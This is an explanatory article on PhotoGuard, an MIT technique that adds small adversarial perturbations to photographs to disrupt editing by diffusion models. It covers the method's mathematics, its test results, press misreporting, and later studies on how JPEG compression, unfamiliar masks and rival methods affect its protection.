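# PhotoGuard: protecting photographs against AI-powered editing

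## What is PhotoGuard, and what problem was it meant to solve?

PhotoGuard is a method for protecting photographs against editing by generative AI. Before posting a photograph, the owner runs it through a program that slightly changes its pixel values, in a pattern that is hard to see. If someone then edits the photograph with a model such as Stable Diffusion, the result looks unrealistic. Five researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method: Hadi Salman, Alaa Khaddaj, Guillaume Leclerc, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry, who led the group. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), they call the procedure immunization and the pattern a perturbation. The word "immunization" can mislead, because the program computes each perturbation for one photograph and against one model.

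### Origin and publication

The idea came from a television interview. On October 25, 2022, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, discussed AI-generated images on *The Daily Show*. The host, Trevor Noah, asked whether there was a way to avoid a world "where nothing is real, and everything that's real, isn't", as Gizmodo's *Who Is Working to End the Threat of AI-Generated Deepfakes* recounts. In a Twitter thread on November 3, Madry offered a partial answer that students in the group had put together over a weekend. The demonstration used a photograph of Noah with the comedian Michael Kosta. An image generator could turn the original into a convincing new picture of the two men, but it could not do the same with the immunized copy.

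The group put its code online, and Salman told Gizmodo that the program needed only a few seconds per photo. Madry described it as more a proof of concept than a product. The group already knew the central technique well, which makes the speed of the work less surprising. Madry was the first author of a 2018 paper that Salman and colleagues cite for the technique, and Ilyas had co-written another paper that year on making such perturbations robust.

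The full paper followed in February 2023. Salman and colleagues then published it in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, which met from July 23 to 29 that year. The conference program lists it as an oral presentation. On July 31, MIT put out a news release, *Using AI to protect against AI image manipulation* (MIT EECS), and most of the press coverage drew on it.

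### The misuse, and why the aim was only to raise its cost

In the paper's scenario, someone downloads a photograph of a person from the internet, types a description of the change they want, and has an off-the-shelf model make the edit. In the MIT EECS release, Salman said a malicious editor might alter personal pictures for blackmail, bully children at school, or fake an explosion at a landmark, which could move markets. Salman added that by the time the deception is discovered, the damage to a reputation or bank account has often been done.

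Detection software looks for signs of forgery in a finished picture, and a watermark labels a model's output as AI-made, so both apply only once the fake exists. Salman and colleagues present immunization, which protects a photo before anyone edits it, as a complement to them. Other researchers had tried similar defenses against generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator. Diffusion models made the problem worse because users could now describe an edit in ordinary words and get a much better picture.

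A company can also put filters on its own service, and OpenAI had some in 2022. Gizmodo found Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, much more reluctant to restrict what people made. A filter on one company's website doesn't affect an open model that a malicious editor runs at home, while a perturbation is part of the photograph and is there whichever model the editor uses.

PhotoGuard cannot rule out malicious editing altogether, as Salman and colleagues acknowledge on the first page of their paper. People could already fake pictures with Photoshop, but large generative models made it possible to produce realistic fakes without special skills or expensive equipment. ExtremeTech, in a report excerpted in APH Networks' *MIT's ‘PhotoGuard’ Prevents AI From Editing Your Images*, likewise noted that manual editing takes time, effort and skill, and that diffusion models remove the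 need for all three. Salman and colleagues therefore set out to make AI editing harder, or to "alter the economics" of it.

This aim is modest, and the method should be judged by it. A protection can still be worth having if it stops casual editors but not a patient expert. It does not achieve its aim if getting around it is about as easy as making the edit.

The threat has since become common. In late December 2025, the social network X gave its users a one-click way to edit posted images with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, so a malicious editor no longer had to download the photo. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29. The researchers drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made in that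 period and classed 65% of the sample as sexualized, a category that included photorealistic people in underwear or swimwear. They did not see the prompts or source pictures, so they could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs or how many lacked the subject's consent. The 3 million is therefore an upper limit on the number of sexualized edits, which could be much lower. People did make such edits, though. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes non-consensual sexualized images of real people that users made from ordinary photos posted online.

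In a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by RMIT University in Australia, 7% had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18, according to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026). The figure covers threats and the sharing of images as well as their creation or alteration, so it too is broader than photo editing. A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

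### How a latent diffusion model edits a photograph

PhotoGuard perturbs photos to disrupt edits by latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. Salman and colleagues targeted these models because all the popular open-source diffusion models at the time were of this type.

A diffusion model learns from images that its developers have deliberately spoiled. Take an image x₀ and add a little random noise, then a little more, for T steps:

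xₜ₊₁ = aₜxₜ + bₜn

Here n is fresh random noise at each step, and the numbers aₜ and bₜ set how much of the old image remains and how much noise is added. After enough steps, only noise remains. During training, a neural network receives the noisy images and learns to predict the noise that was added. Starting from pure noise and repeatedly subtracting the noise the network predicts produces a new image that resembles those in the training data.

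"Latent" means that the noising and denoising happen on a compressed code rather than on the pixels. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns the image x into a code z₀ = E(x), and a decoder turns the denoised code back into pixels. Working on the code makes the model faster and cheaper to train. A text prompt steers the process by entering the network as numbers at every denoising step.

Editing works the same way, except that the model starts from a real photograph's code with noise added, rather than from pure noise. Some of the photograph's content survives the noise, and the denoising steps then build an image that fits both that content and the prompt. Given a picture of a white cow on a beach and the prompt "black cow on the beach", the model should produce a similar beach with a black cow.

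Editors often want to keep part of a picture unchanged, so they supply a mask, a black-and-white map that marks the regions the model should preserve. One of the paper's main examples is a photo of Noah and Kosta watching a tennis match. Given a mask that covers only their heads and a prompt for two men in a wedding, the model generates suits and a new setting around their real faces. Masking is useful to a malicious editor because the real faces make the fake believable.

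Both kinds of edit pass the photograph through the encoder. If small pixel changes can push the encoder's output far from the correct one, every later step works from a bad encoding. One of PhotoGuard's two methods exploits this weakness, and the other targets the whole process from photo to finished edit.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

That small pixel changes can have large effects was an old finding by 2022. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a model misreads it. The standard case is an image classifier. Let f be the classifier, x a picture, and y a wrong label that someone wants the classifier to give. The task is to find a perturbation δ that makes the loss

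L(f(x + δ), y)

as small as possible, where the loss measures how far the classifier's answer is from y. There is one constraint: no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε, the perturbation budget. Without the budget the problem would be trivial, since one could simply replace the picture with another.

In security research, the person who makes an adversarial example is usually the attacker. With PhotoGuard, the photograph's owner, or someone acting for the owner, makes one to protect the picture. The paper calls its two protective methods the encoder attack and the diffusion attack because they work by attacking the editing model.

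The usual way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training a neural network means computing how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the network's internal weights, and then nudging the weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and does the same with the pixels. In its common form each step is

δ ← clip(δ − k · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L shows which direction would raise the loss. PGD moves each value by a fixed amount k in the opposite direction. The "projection" step then clips any value outside the budget back to the nearest limit. PGD then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

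Salman and colleagues use a budget of 16/255, a step size of 2/255 and 200 steps. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value that starts at 120 can therefore end up anywhere from 104 to 136. Eight steps in the same direction reach the limit, and the remaining steps are mostly used to find the right combination of increases and decreases across the image. They chose the budget to be large enough to disturb the model but too small for a viewer to notice.

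Running PGD in this form requires computing gradients through the model, which means having the model's weights. Stable Diffusion's weights were public, but those of DALL-E and Midjourney, two commercial image generators, were not.

### What the press made of it

Several news reports mistook background examples in MIT's press release for a statement of what PhotoGuard could do. The MIT EECS release opened by naming DALL-E and Midjourney as examples of how easy image generation had become. VentureBeat described PhotoGuard as designed to combat such models, and Boston.com, in a passage that MIT News quotes, also named the two as models the tool was designed to resist. The paper's experiments used version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion. Salman and colleagues write that their methods can be applied to other diffusion models, but they report no test on DALL-E or Midjourney.

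VentureBeat also wrote that PhotoGuard can "detect" perturbations, but it only adds them. The error may come from the MIT release, which describes perturbations as invisible to people but detectable by computer models. The release also wrongly defines the latent representation as the data that describe every pixel's color and position, which is just the image, and describes the encoder attack as making minor adjustments to it. The latent representation is the encoder's compressed code for the image, and the attack makes minor adjustments to the pixels to cause a large change in that code.

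An earlier report, PetaPixel's *‘Photoguard’ Stops Your Pictures Being Manipulated by AI*, from March 2023, made a different mistake by calling the technique data poisoning, as Gizmodo had in November, and writing as if it protected photos that a generator had trained on. Data poisoning means tampering with the material a model learns from. The perturbations in the paper's experiments act on an already trained model when someone gives it the photo to edit. A photographer who hoped to keep a portfolio from being useful as training data would have been misled.

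PetaPixel mentioned none of the paper's limits. Salman and colleagues had stated that cropping, rotating or filtering the image may disable the perturbation, and that a perturbation that works on today's models may not work on later ones. Other outlets covered the limits better. Before the paper existed, Gizmodo consulted two outside computer scientists, Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Gautam Kamath of the University of Waterloo, who both doubted that protection on a posted photo would hold up against future systems. The Decoder's *MIT's PhotoGuard aims to protect original images from AI manipulation and deepfakes* said that cropping, rotation and added noise could be used to attack the protection, and reported the researchers' proposal that model developers should offer immunization themselves. The MIT release said that PhotoGuard was not a panacea.

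VentureBeat had trouble explaining how PhotoGuard works, but it gave ordinary readers the most useful warning. It reported that the tool was not ready for deployment and that the researchers advised people not to immunize their photos with it yet.

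## How does the added pattern spoil an edit, and how well did it work?

PhotoGuard has two methods. The encoder attack corrupts the photograph's compressed code, while the diffusion attack targets the finished edit. Both visibly ruin the edits that Salman and colleagues show in their paper. It is less clear whether they would stop a malicious editor, because the tests gave the defender some advantages and the scores do not measure realism.

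### The encoder attack

For the encoder attack, Salman and colleagues look for the perturbation

δ_encoder = arg min ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the photograph, δ is a candidate perturbation and E is the encoder, so E(x + δ) is the code of the altered photo. The defender chooses z_target, the code that the photo should appear to have. Salman and colleagues suggest the code of a plain gray image. The expression ‖…‖₂² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two codes. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the condition on the right is the perturbation budget. "Arg min" means the δ that makes the sum smallest within that budget.

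The resulting picture still looks like the photo to a person, but the encoder gives it a code close to that of a gray rectangle. The model builds its edit on that code.

The photos in the paper's experiments measure 512 by 512 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 786,432 values in total. In each step, PGD moves every value by 2 in whichever direction brings the photo's code closer to the gray one, unless the value hits a limit. The value in the earlier example starts at 120 and has to stay between 104 and 136. Suppose earlier steps have brought it to 135. If raising it would bring the codes closer, PGD adds 2, gets 137, and clips the result to 136. If raising it would increase the distance, PGD subtracts 2 and the value becomes 133.

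The perturbation works because hundreds of thousands of small changes, each with little effect alone, push the code in the same direction. Random noise of the same strength is uncoordinated, so its effects largely cancel out.

Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the paper's equation rather than its pseudocode. Read literally, the pseudocode subtracts the whole accumulated perturbation from the picture again at every step. A value that PGD kept pushing one way would have moved by a total of 2, then 6, 12 and 20, exceeding the budget at the fourth step. The code in the researchers' demo on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, avoids this by clipping each new picture to within the budget of the original photo.

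### The diffusion attack

The encoder attack leaves the text prompt in force. The prompt enters at the denoising steps, and the encoder attack changes only what the model receives before them. When the prompt asks for two men in a wedding, the model still produces two men in wedding suits, though with visual flaws that give the picture away. Salman and colleagues wanted the model to ignore the prompt as well, so the diffusion attack works on the final picture:

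δ_diffusion = arg min ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The function f is the whole model, from the encoder through the denoising steps to the decoder, so f(x + δ) is the edited image. The target x_target is now a picture, such as a gray rectangle or random noise. Since the prompt helps shape f's output, a perturbation that drives it toward gray has to overcome the prompt too, and in the wedding example this makes the suits disappear.

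The notation f(x + δ) omits the prompt, the mask and the random noise that the model starts from, all of which also affect the edit. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) include all three in the same kind of objective in *DiffusionGuard*, a paper on a rival protection method. The defender cannot know which prompt or mask a stranger will use and has to pick some in advance, although the encoder attack needs no prompt.

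The diffusion attack also needs far more memory. To find out how each pixel affects the loss, the program works backward through every operation the model performed (backpropagation), which normally requires storing the intermediate results. The encoder attack involves only one pass through one network, while the diffusion attack involves the encoder, many runs of the denoising network, and the decoder. The paper's edits use 100 denoising steps, so 200 PGD steps through the full process would also mean running the denoising network at least 20,000 times. Memory ran out even on the researchers' largest graphics processor, an Nvidia A100 with 40 GB, so they backpropagated through only a few denoising steps. This approximates the true gradient, but they report that the resulting perturbations still worked.

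Even so, PhotoGuard is slow. *DiffVax* (2024), which introduces a faster method, reports that PhotoGuard needs more than 10 minutes and at least 15 GB of memory per image, presumably for the diffusion attack. Salman quoted a few seconds per photo to Gizmodo in 2022, but that figure was for the original weekend demonstration.

### The 2023 tests

Salman and colleagues tested two kinds of edit on Stable Diffusion v1.5. In the simpler kind, the model redraws the whole image to match a prompt, such as turning a white cow on a beach black or making a cat play poker. They show the encoder attack spoiling these edits but give no results for the diffusion attack. The harder kind uses a mask to keep a person's face and replaces everything else. They show both attacks on these edits, and the edited images look less realistic with the diffusion attack. All the masked examples in the appendix are photos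 of one or two men.

To measure the effect, the researchers made 60 edits using a variety of images and prompts, and compared the edit of each immunized photo with the edit of the unprotected original. As a baseline, they did the same with photos that had random noise of equal strength added.

| Added to the photo | FID (higher = less alike) | SSIM (lower = less alike) | PSNR, in decibels (lower = less alike) |
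|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.57 | 0.75 | 19.21 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 | 14.91 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 | 13.58 |

FID compares two sets of images using features extracted by a neural network. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two pictures, with 1 meaning identical, and PSNR compares them pixel by pixel. The February 2023 paper and the ICML version give the same figures. The three rows rank in the same order on eight other similarity measures.

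The random-noise row is the most useful part of this table because it separates the effect of a carefully computed perturbation on Stable Diffusion from that of noise of the same strength. Salman and colleagues point out that FID is far from zero for both attacks, but so is the FID for random noise, even though they describe those edits as almost identical to the unprotected ones. FID tends to run high on small sets of images, which may be part of the reason. The gap between each attack and the noise is therefore more informative, and it is substantial. SSIM varied from edit to edit with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so over 60 edits a fall in the average from 0.75 to 0.58 is very unlikely to be chance.

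The researchers also checked how well the edits fit their prompts, using CLIP, a neural network trained on pictures with captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into lists of numbers and compares them to produce a score, which is higher when the fit is better. On the same 60 edits, the diffusion attack lowered the score, as expected if the model ignored the prompt. They did not report this test for the encoder attack.

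### Difference from the unprotected edit is a weak test

Nearly all of these numbers measure how much the edit of an immunized photo differs from one particular edit of the unprotected photo. But a malicious editor would accept any convincing picture that shows what they asked for, and a diffusion model can produce many such pictures from one photo and one prompt.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, asked a model to turn a woman in a photo into a witch. The edit of the unprotected photo gave her heavy makeup. When they immunized the photo with PhotoGuard's diffusion attack, and separately with another protection method, the edits gave her features such as a pointed hat. Both protections failed because she was still a witch in both edits, even though PSNR against the unprotected edit was 14.50 in one case and 21.32 in the other. The lower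 figure is about the average that Salman and colleagues report for their attacks.

Dong and colleagues propose counting an immunization as successful only if the edit fails to show what the prompt asked for or is visibly too damaged to use. They have a competing method to promote, but their definition is better, and it is close to what PhotoGuard set out to do. Salman and colleagues base their claim that edits became unrealistic on the pictures in their paper and their own inspection of them. The pictures are persuasive, but they don't show how often immunization makes edits unrealistic.

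The choice of random seeds may also have exaggerated the effect. A seed is a number that fixes the random noise in an edit, so the same photo, prompt, settings and seed give the same result. For each photo, Salman and colleagues searched for a seed that produced a realistic edit of the unprotected version, then used it on the immunized version. Keeping the seed fixed was reasonable because a bad result then couldn't be blamed on an unlucky seed. The selection of seeds also can't explain the whole effect, since adding random noise to the photos left the edits almost unchanged.

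But this procedure let the malicious editor search for a good seed only before immunization, whereas a real one would search afterward. The instructions for the Hugging Face demo tell users to keep changing the seed until they get a realistic edit of the unprotected photo, and nothing prevents someone from doing the same with an immunized one. If, for illustration, 5% of seeds gave a passable edit of an immunized photo, someone who tried 20 seeds would have a 64% chance of getting at least one such edit. Salman and colleagues do not report the real percentage, which may be the most important missing number for a method that aims to make editing harder.

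### When protected photos follow the prompt better

The most awkward result for PhotoGuard is that edits of immunized photos often fit the prompt better than edits of the originals did. Tang, Ayambem and colleagues at Lehigh University reported this in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025).

They used Flickr8k, a collection of more than 8,000 captioned photos, and had a language model rewrite a caption of each photo into two prompts. One stayed close to the original. For a young girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin, the close prompt was a young boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house. The other was unrelated, such as two cats on a couch. They then edited each photo with and without PhotoGuard, using Stable Diffusion v1.5 and the same five seeds for every photo, fixed in advance, which avoids the seed selection in the 2023 tests. They scored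 how well each edit fit its prompt with CLIP-S, which is based on CLIP, and PAC-S++, a related measure designed to agree better with human judgment.

| Share of cases where the protected photo's edit fit the prompt at least as well | CLIP-S | PAC-S++ |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k, close prompt | 54.23% | 61.82% |
| Flickr8k, unrelated prompt | 61.54% | 67.79% |
| Restyling (Flickr1024) | 77.54% | 68.43% |

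In the restyling test, the model was asked to redo photos from another collection, Flickr1024, in one of seven art styles. In the breakdown by style in the paper's *Supplemental Material*, Cubism has the highest share, at 93% on CLIP-S, and Surrealism the lowest, at 58% on PAC-S++.

If the perturbation had no effect on the fit, these shares would be around 50%, so the 54% for close prompts is only slightly above that. None of the percentages measures how much better the fit was. But all of them are above 50%, and they should have been well below it if the protection worked by making the model ignore the prompt.

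Tang and colleagues suggest that the perturbation makes the photo's code noisier. A diffusion model replaces noise with new content, guided by the prompt, so a noisier start gives the prompt more influence. They saw the same trend when they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise, which supports this explanation.

Their conclusion that the protection fails is harder to accept. They count an edit as a success for the malicious editor if it matches the prompt and shares some content with the original photo, but they report scores only for the match with the prompt. Someone who wants to show a particular girl in a false setting gains nothing from a well-made picture of a different girl, which they could have generated from text alone. Losing the original subject could even raise the score, because the model no longer has to fit the prompt around what was in the photo. The problem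 is clearest with the unrelated prompts, since a good picture of two cats on a couch doesn't need to include the girl. It also affects the restyling scores, because a picture can be thoroughly Cubist without resembling the photo.

Tang and colleagues describe both of PhotoGuard's attacks but do not name the one they used in their experiments. It was probably the encoder attack, because they edited whole images without a mask, and the code that Salman and colleagues published has a ready-made notebook for such edits only with that attack. Its diffusion-attack notebook is for masked edits. Salman and colleagues had expected that the prompt would still influence the edit under the encoder attack. If Tang and colleagues did use it, the two CLIP results do not conflict, because the 2023 paper found a worse fit with the diffusion attack and the 2025 paper found a slightly better one with the encoder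 attack.

CLIP is a rough measure of both. Dong and colleagues show that an unedited photo can get a higher CLIP score for a description that mentions a crown than an edited version in which the person wears one. Small shifts in these scores are therefore weak evidence about individual pictures.

### Masked edits, and masks the defender did not expect

When the edit uses a mask, the objection about the lost subject mostly doesn't apply, because the real face stays in the picture whatever the perturbation does. The remaining issue is whether the new surroundings match the prompt and look real. The PhotoGuard paper treats this kind of edit as the most important.

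Choi and colleagues tested PhotoGuard on a larger scale, using 42 images, mostly celebrity portraits, with five masks and ten prompts each, for 2,100 edits in all. They computed the perturbation using one of the five masks, by optimizing the output image as in the diffusion attack, and kept the paper's budget of 16/255. Then they edited the photos with that mask and with the four others, which they had drawn by hand around the same subject.

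With the mask the defender had used, PhotoGuard lowered the average CLIP score from 30.15 to 27.89. With the other four masks, it lowered the score only from 30.72 to 30.30. Two other measures, one of which also accounts for image quality, show the same pattern. PhotoGuard had no more computing time than the competing methods in this comparison. It might have done somewhat better with more, but the difference in results between the masks would be hard to explain by a lack of computing time.

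This happens because the model in a masked edit receives only the part of the photo that the editor wants to keep, so any perturbation outside that part has no effect. PGD tuned the perturbation to work as a whole within one outline. If the editor draws a tighter outline around the face, some of the pattern is lost and the rest no longer produces the intended result. The Hugging Face demo avoids this problem by immunizing the photo with the same mask that the user has just drawn for the edit, but someone who posts a portrait online doesn't know what mask an editor will use.

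This failure would hardly have shown up in PSNR. With the unfamiliar masks, edits of PhotoGuard-protected photos still averaged a PSNR of 14.53 when compared with edits of the unprotected photos, slightly lower than the 14.91 that Salman and colleagues reported for the encoder attack. The protection changed the edits about as much as in the 2023 tests, but they matched their prompts almost as well as edits of unprotected photos did.

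Choi and colleagues also asked people to compare edits of photos protected by PhotoGuard with edits of photos protected by DiffusionGuard. With the familiar mask, the raters judged the DiffusionGuard edit worse in 41.9% of cases and the PhotoGuard edit worse in 25.0%, with the rest tied. DiffusionGuard therefore gave stronger protection, but the comparison doesn't show how often an edit of a PhotoGuard image would fool someone. Part of DiffusionGuard's advantage comes from varying the outline of the mask at each PGD step, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on any one shape. PhotoGuard's diffusion attack can use the same method. However, DiffusionGuard still worked less well with unfamiliar masks, lowering the CLIP score by 1.67 points, compared with 3.60 for the familiar mask.

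## Does the protection survive ordinary changes to the image?

Websites shrink and recompress photographs, people crop them or take screenshots, and editing models resize them. Any processing that weakens a protective perturbation counts as purification, even if nobody intends that effect. Salman and colleagues warned that cropping, rotation or filters might disable the perturbation, but they considered the problem solvable. They pointed to earlier research on robust perturbations, including the 2018 paper that Ilyas co-wrote.

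The standard technique in that research is expectation over transformation. PhotoGuard's encoder attack looks for a perturbation that works on the immunized photo exactly as it stands. A robust version would look for one that works on average over many altered copies:

δ_robust = arg min (average over t) ‖E(t(x + δ)) − z_target‖₂², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here t is a random change, such as a small rotation or a crop, and the other symbols are as before. At each step, PGD alters the current picture at random and computes the gradient through the altered copy. A perturbation that works only when every pixel stays in place does badly on most copies, so PGD moves away from it. The same small budget now has to cover many possible changes, which usually weakens the protection of the unaltered photo. Salman and colleagues proposed this remedy but did not test it.

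### JPEG compression

The first outside test came in April 2023, two months after the paper, and used JPEG compression, a change that Salman and colleagues had not listed. In *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing*, Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein (2023) immunized photos with PhotoGuard's public code and saved them as JPEGs before editing them with Stable Diffusion v1.5. In one example, they asked the model to put a dog in heavy rain. When the encoder attack protected the photo, the edit showed a different dog, whose front paw blended into a kind of foam. When they compressed the protected photo first, the edit looked much like the edit of the unprotected photo. Compressing photos protected by the diffusion attack also made the clothing and backgrounds in a masked edit more realistic.

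Light JPEG compression was enough to defeat the protection. On the usual quality scale, which runs up to 100, the encoder attack stopped working between 95 and 85, and the diffusion attack between 85 and 75. Many programs save photos in that range by default.

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from smooth shading to fine checks. It then divides the amount of each pattern by a number from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. If the amount of a pattern is 43 and the table's number is 10, JPEG stores 4, which decodes to 40. If a perturbation had raised the amount to 44.5, JPEG would still store 4, and that part of the perturbation would be lost. The table generally has larger numbers for finer patterns, so small changes in fine detail are the most likely to disappear. JPEG also usually stores color at reduced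 resolution, which removes more of the perturbation.

Blurring also removes fine detail, but blurring the dog photo did not restore the edits, although the original dog seemed to start coming back with a strong median blur. Rotating or flipping the photo did not restore the edits either. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that rotations and flips make little difference to the encoder. They are more cautious about blur because it also damages the photo, so a bad edit of a blurred photo does not prove that the perturbation survived. JPEG rounding, by contrast, mostly spares the strong edges that make a picture recognizable.

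This evidence consists of a few example pictures, with no count of how often compression made editing work again. The perturbations may also have been weaker than those in the PhotoGuard paper. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the settings in the public notebooks, with 40 PGD steps instead of 200 and a budget of 0.1. If that budget refers to Stable Diffusion's pixel scale of −1 to 1, it equals about 13/255, compared with 16/255 in the paper.

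A larger test by Choi and colleagues supports the result, though. They used the paper's budget and the same mask for protection and editing, compressed immunized photos at quality 90, and scored the edits with CLIP. Compression raised the average score for PhotoGuard images from 27.9 to 29.7, compared with 30.15 for unprotected photos, which means it removed about four-fifths of the protective effect. On ImageReward, which measures picture quality as well as fit with the prompt, edits of the compressed PhotoGuard images scored slightly better than edits of unprotected photos.

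This is a serious weakness for a method that aims to make editing harder. A malicious editor doesn't need to know that a photo is protected, because a website or screenshot tool may compress the photo before they see it.

### The owner has to move first

A perturbation could be made to withstand JPEG compression by including an approximation of JPEG in the loss. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that other researchers had already done this for adversarial examples, but they doubt that it would solve the problem.

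One reason is the order in which the two sides act. In the usual contest over adversarial examples, a company deploys a classifier with some defense, and an attacker then studies the defense and computes a perturbation to beat it. Acting last gives the attacker a large advantage. JPEG compression, for example, was once proposed as a defense for classifiers, but it held up poorly against attackers who planned for it. With PhotoGuard, the owner publishes the perturbation first, and a malicious editor can then study it for years and use tools that didn't exist when the owner posted the photo. The research that Salman and colleagues cited for their remedy therefore may not carry over, since much of the success it reported came from acting last.

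The other reason is that people can still recognize what is in an immunized photo. This shows that the content can be recovered despite the perturbation, so a good enough program should be able to recover it too. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that such perturbations are so far inadequate when the stakes are high, no matter how they are optimized.

The argument from human vision is weaker than the argument about the order of moves because it shows that recovery is possible, but not that it is easy. If recovery took an expert a week, PhotoGuard would still have met its aim. How easy recovery is depends on the available tools, which improve after the photo is posted.

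Work on related protections suggests that removing PhotoGuard's protection already takes little effort. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, used generally available tools to defeat Glaze and similar programs, which add perturbations to artworks to stop models from learning an artist's style. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, defeated six other protections with ordinary image generators. Neither group tested PhotoGuard.

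Glaze's developers replied that imperfect protection is still worth having, as with antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful without any guarantee about the future. They released an update, Glaze 2.1, that better resists the new technique, and they expect artists to treat their images again as the program improves.

The reply is more convincing for artists than for people in ordinary photographs. Unlike antivirus software, the protection can't be updated on copies of a photo that someone has already downloaded. Artists can at least protect their new work, and someone imitating a style generally wants many examples of it, but a malicious editor may need only one portrait.

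### Three attempts at a more durable perturbation

Several groups have modified PhotoGuard to make its protection last longer. Besides varying the mask, Choi and colleagues' DiffusionGuard changes what the perturbation targets. Choi and colleagues noticed that models built for masked editing produce fine features, such as a face, in the first denoising step, whereas ordinary diffusion models start with rough outlines and add detail later. DiffusionGuard therefore makes the noise predicted in that first step as large as possible, instead of targeting the finished picture. This requires only one pass through the denoising network per PGD step.

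DiffusionGuard was less fragile than PhotoGuard under compression too. In the test at quality 90, edits of images protected by DiffusionGuard had an average CLIP score of 28.4, against 29.7 for PhotoGuard. Compression still removed about half of DiffusionGuard's effect.

*DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) also attacks the encoder, but it changes JPEG's rounded pattern amounts instead of individual pixels. It converts the photo into these amounts, uses PGD to change them by up to one whole step, and decodes the result into a picture. In the earlier example, the stored 4 could become a 5. Later compression does not simply round such a change away, as long as it is no harsher than the quality level the owner planned for. The owner can plan for harsher compression, but that makes the perturbation easier to see.

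Bala and colleagues tested DCT-Shield on 150 photos with InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion that takes editing instructions. Without compression, DCT-Shield disrupted edits about as much as PhotoGuard but changed the photos' appearance less, with an FID of 35.0 between protected and original photos, compared with 57.8 for PhotoGuard. In JPEG tests at four quality levels from 95 to 65, DCT-Shield kept more of its effect than the older methods did.

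*BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) is meant to resist a wider range of purification. Natural photos contain much more broad shading than fine texture, in fairly regular proportions. PGD upsets this balance by adding too much fine texture. People may not notice the excess, but software that models what photos normally look like can detect and remove it. BlurGuard keeps PhotoGuard's encoder attack and blurs only the perturbation, by a different amount in each region. An added loss term penalizes departures from the original photo's balance of coarse and fine detail.

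Their test is harder than most because it put each of 80 protected photos through seven kinds of purification and counted only the worst result for the defender. This approximates a malicious editor who tries several tools and keeps the best picture. FID, which here measures how much edits of protected photos differ from edits of unprotected ones, fell from 202.0 to 92.2 for PhotoGuard and from 116.2 to 107.9 for BlurGuard.

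Kim and colleagues report that BlurGuard keeps 93% of its effectiveness and PhotoGuard 46%, but these percentages make the difference sound larger than it is. BlurGuard began with a much weaker effect, and after purification the two methods' FID scores were only about 16 points apart. FID can also be well above zero without any protection. In the 2023 tests, random noise alone scored about 83. Those tests used different images, so the figures are not directly comparable, but some of the 108 and 92 points remaining after purification probably have nothing to do with protection.

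### Why a 2026 study found compression harmless

In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) tested PhotoGuard and three similar methods and concluded that routine processing is generally not enough to defeat them. This seems to contradict the JPEG findings, but what they measured explains most of the conflict.

In their processing test, they compressed, blurred, cropped or flipped each protected photo, or changed its brightness and contrast, and then used neural networks to compare the result with the original photo. The networks recognize faces, artistic styles or objects, depending on the picture, and a lower similarity score counts as stronger protection. Before any processing, PhotoGuard images scored 0.900 and unprotected photos 1.000. After processing, the gap was still 0.08 to 0.09. The perturbation therefore still affected the networks used for scoring, but because the test involved no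 AI editing, it does not show whether the perturbation would still spoil an edit.

A separate test used InstructPix2Pix to edit photos that had not been compressed first. Edits of PhotoGuard images had an average similarity to the original of 0.453, compared with 0.729 for edits of unprotected photos. This is good evidence that immunization makes the model lose more of the original subject, which matters to someone whose face a malicious editor wants to use. The test does not show whether this effect survives compression.

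| Test of PhotoGuard | Editing model | JPEG quality | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95 to 65 | Appearance of edits made after compression | Realistic edits returned |
| Choi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion Inpainting | 90 | Fit of those edits with the prompt | Most of the effect lost |
| Tang and Bharati, processing | None | 70 and 50 | Similarity of compressed photo to original | Little change |
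| Tang and Bharati, editing | InstructPix2Pix | No compression | Similarity of edit to original | 0.453, against 0.729 unprotected |

Compression levels cannot explain the disagreement, because Tang and Bharati compressed their photos more heavily than was needed to restore edits in 2023, which should have removed more of the protection. The editing models also differed, but the processing test didn't use one. The tests measured protection differently, and only the two that edited photos after compressing them are direct evidence of whether PhotoGuard survives JPEG.

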